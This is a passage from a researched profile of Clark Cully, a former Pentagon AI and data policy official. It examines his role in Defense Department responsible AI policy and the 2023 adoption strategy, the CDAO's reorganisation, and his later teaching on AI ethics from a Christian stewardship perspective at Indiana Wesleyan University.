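- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

The principles are too general to help an engineer decide how much bias is acceptable or a buyer decide which tests to put in a contract. Hicks began to fill this gap in 2021 by setting out six areas for action: governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the life cycle of a product from design to use, the requirements for new systems, shared tools and partnerships, and the workforce. In June 2022 she signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which breaks these areas into 64 lines of effort.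 The CDAO announced it on 22 June in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). Martell testified nine months later that the CDAO was leading or taking part in more than 40 of the lines. One result was a toolkit for staff who build and manage AI, which the CDAO calls the pathway's "cornerstone".

Cully's part in this is uncertain. Much of the preparation must have happened while he was still deputy chief data officer, because Hicks signed the pathway only three weeks after the CDAO reached full operation. Diane Staheli, a researcher from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, took charge of responsible AI later in 2022. Her job was to steer the policies, practices, standards and metrics for building and buying trustworthy AI, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*.

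Staheli did not work in Cully's directorate. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, from December 2022, she said that she had joined the "AI Assurance Directorate". Jane Pinelis was chief of AI assurance, which involves testing whether a system does what it should, safely and reliably. In a 2025 CDAO organisation chart, assurance had been combined with acquisition but was still outside the policy directorate. If the post had the same duties under Cully as under Turner, Cully oversaw the general approach while Staheli and the assurance staff did most of the detailed work. That split is sensible because the people who write a policy are poorly placed to judge whether a given system meets it. But it also means that Cully's claim that he "oversaw AI policy" does not make him the department's head of responsible AI.

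He was also not in charge of the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The main rules are in DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Under Secretary for Policy's office was responsible for the directive and its revision in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a policy official there, later spoke publicly about the department's updated AI strategies and organisation (Clark, *DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment*).

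### The 2023 adoption strategy

Cully says he "authored" a strategy for data, analytics and AI, his largest claim from these years. He evidently means the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced the department's first AI strategy (2018) and the data strategy that he also says he wrote.

The department based the new strategy on a pyramid that it called the AI hierarchy of needs. Good data is at the bottom. Analytics comes next, to show leaders what is happening in their own area, and responsible AI is at the top. Enablers such as skilled staff surround the pyramid. The department set six goals:

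1. Improve data by making the offices that produce it responsible for it, as they would be for a product with customers.
2. Build useful tools for business and combat together with the people who will use them.
3. Strengthen governance and remove rules that slow adoption without good reason.
4. Invest in infrastructure that remains federated but works together.
5. Work more closely with allies, companies, universities and other agencies. Leaders should first reuse what the military already has, then buy, and build something new only as a last resort.
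6. Hire, retrain and keep more people with digital skills.

Under the fourth goal, organisations with common needs should share services, and those with specialised needs should keep their own. As an exception, the department wanted to centralise some platforms for developing AI because few people knew how to customise such systems safely.

For all six goals, the department favoured an "agile" approach, in which developers release a simple version early, learn from its users and keep improving it. If a commander asked for a complex model to compare many courses of action, for example, the developers could first supply a dashboard of the current situation, which is quicker to build and may help the commander ask better questions. The department wanted to deploy improvements in hours or days instead of months or years. It said it would manage the risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous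 deployment", reasoning that frequent feedback exposes faults and bias sooner than lengthy planning does.

That argument is stronger for a supply dashboard than for software that helps choose targets, where the first serious error could kill someone. The department did include testers in the feedback cycle and required rigorous testing before wide adoption. It also promised "risk-adjusted" governance, but did not clearly define which uses were suited to learning from mistakes.

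The strategy was also vague about how to measure success. Military organisations had 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying it out, and the CDAO was to review progress every year, but the performance indicators would come later. The 2020 strategy had at least listed objectives. The Defense Innovation Board's later complaint about poor implementation also applies to this strategy.

The claim that Cully wrote the strategy comes from his CV and does not appear to have been confirmed elsewhere. The strategy has a foreword by Hicks, and the CDAO credited Cully only with helping to "pave the way" for its policy team's work on strategy. The pyramid was also a group effort. Martell presented an earlier version to Congress in March 2023 and said that he and his team had developed it after reviewing the department's needs and talking to experts.

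The timing suggests that Cully could have played a large part in drafting the strategy, but perhaps not in the final text. Security reviewers cleared it for publication on 27 June 2023, and the Pentagon released it that November. Cully's CV gives only the year his post ended, 2023. According to Turner's biography, Turner was shaping the strategy's "development and promulgation" as acting head of policy. This suggests that Cully left before it was finished, but the biography is undated, so this is not certain.

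The content also resembles what Cully had said in 2021, but Spirk shared those views, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Given his job, Cully very probably led work on the strategy for much of its development. He is unlikely to have been its only author or to have settled the final wording.

Almost no statements by Cully from this period are available. His CV lists about twenty talks, most of them undated. Several clearly date from his time at the CDAO or the months around its creation, including a keynote on creating the office and a talk to the AI Partnership for Defense on lessons from AI transformation. No transcripts or detailed reports of these talks seem to be public. Inside Defense's report on his time at the office quoted only one remark by him, his announcement that he was leaving.

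## When did he leave, and what has he said about AI since?

Cully left the Pentagon in 2023, according to his CV, and started at Indiana Wesleyan University in June 2024. He probably left before November 2023, because John Turner seems to have taken over before the adoption strategy came out that month. An undated Inside Defense report on Cully's departure said he was going to the private sector and quoted his LinkedIn post about "seeking a new challenge in industry".

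This leaves a gap of at least five months between the two jobs, and more likely seven or longer. Cully's CV lists no post for that time, and there seems to be no report of one elsewhere. He may have consulted, or taken a short job that he later left off his CV. Indiana Wesleyan University called him a "defense and tech industry veteran" when it announced his appointment on 18 June 2024, but his CV shows no job at a defence or technology company. Unless he had one during the gap, the phrase must refer to his government work.

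### What became of the policy post

Turner had been the policy directorate's principal director, and before that he worked in the data office, where he helped build a network of data officers across 46 parts of the department, according to CDAO. It is unclear how long he stood in for Cully or whether anyone else held the post before Kaleb Redden. On an organisation chart from February 2025, CDAO still had a deputy for policy, apparently in charge of governance, strategy, international engagement and responsible AI. If so, the directorate had gained responsible AI, which Diane Staheli ran from outside it in Cully's time.

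By 2026 Redden was deputy for policy under the office's new head, Cameron Stanley, who had come from Amazon Web Services (CDAO's *Leadership* has the full list). Of the office's five directorates in 2022, only policy appears on that list under much the same name.

Redden's background resembles Cully's. He has a degree in chemical engineering and held a senior post in nuclear policy, according to CDAO's *Kaleb Redden*. Both worked on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, so they very probably knew each other. Redden came to the CDAO after working on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

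The office changed much more than the post did. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, put the CDAO, which had reported to him, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the office's charter, and 120 days to recommend a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, two widely used data-sharing systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025).

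Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that troops would conclude that AI "isn't a priority", whatever Feinberg intended. He also pointed out that the memo did not mention the links Cully had helped establish between the office and the combatant commands. Michael Horowitz, the former policy official, thought "demoting AI" was "pretty risky" and that success would depend on whether the armed services had already adopted enough AI to do without a powerful central office.

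The department replied that AI would reach the troops faster if the same official oversaw research and deployment. CDAO (2025) presented the move as part of becoming an "AI-first enterprise", and a defence official promised that it would add no layers of review. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the change had made AI "more prominent". He said one practical benefit was that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office.

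Mapes was defending his own organisation, and the critics' worry has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, also once reported to the research and engineering chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered that its director report straight to the Secretary. The paper calls Feinberg's decision "an effective demotion". As part of the case for creating the CDAO, Spirk had wanted its head to be a peer of the officials whose data the head needed, but under Feinberg's decision the head works for one of them.

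Then again, direct access to the deputy secretary had not guaranteed results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) quotes Michael as saying that much of the office's talent had left because it "wasn't moving to capability". He said this in December 2025, the month the department launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI tools to most of its workforce. That is some evidence for Mapes's view. But Douglas Matty, the permanent head appointed in April, was leaving that month for a missile defence project, and the office had lost many other senior people during the year. Cully does not seem to have commented publicly on any of this.

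### Teaching AI at a Christian university

Indiana Wesleyan is a Christian university in Marion, Indiana. Its DeVoe School of Business, Technology and Leadership offers associate to doctoral degrees, many of them online. As chair of the technology division, Cully sets the direction of its programmes in data analytics, AI, information technology and cybersecurity, and supervises their teachers. He says on his CV that he supports 3,000 graduate students. The university also asked him to work beyond the division, integrating AI into the whole curriculum and addressing AI's ethical problems "from a faith-based perspective".

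The division's latest program is a Bachelor of Applied AI Analytics, which Indiana Wesleyan University (2026) announced in July. It is fully online and takes 90 credits, compared with about 120 for most American bachelor's degrees. Students specialise in marketing, human resources or supply chains, and learn to write prompts, interpret data and oversee AI tools. Cully said the shorter course would get graduates "into the field sooner" and that they would learn to make "faster, smarter decisions".

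He also cofounded the university's Center for Applied Ethics & AI, according to his Indiana Wesleyan University profile. The center offers training and events for leaders in business, higher education and the community. It bases its work on "a Christian understanding of ethics and human dignity", but intends the results to be useful to other kinds of organisations. From this description, it is closer to a training and meeting place than a research institute.

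Most of Cully's known public appearances since 2024 have been linked to his employer. In June 2024 he spoke at a workshop in Carmel, near Indianapolis, where hundreds of people came to learn practical uses of AI. The organiser, Blaizing Academy, is a university enterprise, according to Indiana Wesleyan University's *Eleven Fifty Academy Rebrands as Blaizing Academy*. In March 2026 the DeVoe School held its AI³ Summit, intended for business leaders and executive pastors, among others (Indiana Wesleyan University, 2026). Cully was to moderate a panel there on responsible AI and business returns, with speakers from a software company, a hospital system and another university.

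In August 2024, Cully was to lead a discussion of manufacturing at the Indiana Chamber's AI summit, with speakers from Purdue University and two companies, Allegion and Mursix. The topics included AI's effect on the workforce and on small firms, and the difficulty of fitting it into older processes. His only quoted comment in Indiana Wesleyan University's *Indiana Wesleyan Tech Leader Dr. Clark Cully Moderates AI, Advanced Manufacturing Panel* (2024) was that manufacturing is "on the leading edge of the transformation".

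Several descriptions of Cully from these years give him a higher rank than he held. The university's magazine calls him the former chief data officer of the Department of Defense, as does *AI³ Summit*, an event page from Six Feet Up, the software company on his panel. He was deputy to David Spirk, who left after about two years, according to FedScoop's *David Spirk, DOD chief data officer, to depart*. Axios' *Why AI needs a little Hoosier hospitality* (2024) calls Cully a former chief digital and AI officer, which was Craig Martell's job. Neither Cully's CV nor his official CDAO biography lists him in either post, even temporarily.

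The university's 2024 announcement and his faculty profile both give his title correctly. But in July 2026 the university again called him the former chief data officer, and added that he had been "the military's top official for AI strategy". The second description is slightly more defensible, since he ran the directorate that worked on AI strategy. However, Martell, Palmieri and Hicks all outranked him, and Hicks issued the strategies.

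### AI and Christian stewardship

Cully's fullest statement about AI since leaving government is in Indiana Wesleyan University's *Practical Christian Ethics Through Business Education*, an undated magazine article from soon after he arrived there. He said Christians should judge AI, like any technology, by the principle of stewardship, the Christian teaching that people hold their abilities and possessions in trust from God and must answer for how they use them. By that standard, a tool can work well and make money but still be bad. Cully's own measure is whether a technology will "bring greater wholeness to individuals and society".

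He described AI as a way of "amplifying what we are already becoming". If so, AI will make careless people more harmful as well as making careful people more useful, so technical training is not enough. He concluded that teaching about AI must rest on "Christ-centered character". He had made the point more broadly to Axios in 2024, saying that "not everything that's possible is prudent" and that people need to integrate values into their education if AI is to bring prosperity "and not a diminution of our humanity".

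His main worry concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. Because it converses so naturally, he said, people are tempted to go from "offloading cognitive burden" to offloading emotional and relational burdens as well. A student might start by having a chatbot check her statistics homework, then begin telling it her troubles every evening because that is easier than ringing a friend. Cully himself gave the example of using AI as a cure for loneliness. He thought the habit could spread to human relationships, and that people who treat their tools as persons may start to treat other people as tools. Someone used to a chatbot may lose patience with a friend, who has needs and bad days of his own.

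Cully advises people to choose deliberately which problems to use a technology for, instead of using it whenever it is convenient. This is reasonable, but it puts nearly all the responsibility on the user. It is also in some tension with his idea of AI as an amplifier. If the software is so good at conversation that people come to rely on it in ways they would not have chosen, it is doing more than amplifying their character, and the companies that design it share the responsibility. The magazine does not quote him on those companies or on regulation, and it cites no research on how chatbots affect lonely people, some of whom may have no friend to call.

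His strongest claim was that "the biggest risk from AI might be to our spiritual health". He meant the temptation to withdraw into a "curated world" of "digital junk food" and avoid "the messy needs and people around us". He urged particular care over AI entertainment and what it offers to children. Cully said only that this "might" be the biggest risk and did not compare it with job losses, accidents or weapons, so the remark is not a considered ranking of AI's risks.

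He was just as clear about AI's benefits, mostly in education. He said it could adapt teaching to different students' needs, translate between languages, and create immersive simulations and visualisations. These uses help people learn or communicate with one another, which is consistent with his objection to using AI as a substitute for company.

These concerns differ greatly from those in his Pentagon statements. In 2020 and 2021 he treated slowness as a danger, and talked about sharing data, earning the trust of other offices and helping troops to decide faster than an enemy. He now says that technology "worships efficiency", while learning, loving and serving others "may require that we slow down". Part of the difference comes from his change of audience, since an official speaking for a government department has little occasion to discuss spiritual health. His profile also lists an undated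 fellowship at the C.S. Lewis Institute, a Christian teaching organisation, so it is unclear from the profile whether he already held these views at the Pentagon.

Cully still stresses people over technology. When he joined Indiana Wesleyan, he said that "innovation is ultimately about people". Speed also still seems to appeal to him somewhat, judging by how he promoted the new degree. Faster business decisions and slower personal relationships are compatible, but he has not publicly explained where he thinks speed is appropriate and where it is not.

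Cully's longest recorded discussion of AI ethics may be a two-part interview from December 2024 on a podcast sponsored by the university's Office of Academic Innovation. Digital2Learn's *Balancing AI Innovation and Ethical Use w/ Clark Cully, Part One* (2024) is briefly described as a conversation about technology, ethics and leadership. Digital2Learn's *Balancing AI Innovation and Ethical Use w/ Clark Cully Part Two* (2024) is listed as covering the theology and philosophy of AI, ethical innovation and cybersecurity. Neither description mentions military AI or the possibility of advanced AI causing a catastrophe, and no transcript seems to be public. Cully doesn't discuss either subject in his other published remarks since 2024, so there is no basis for assigning him a position on them.
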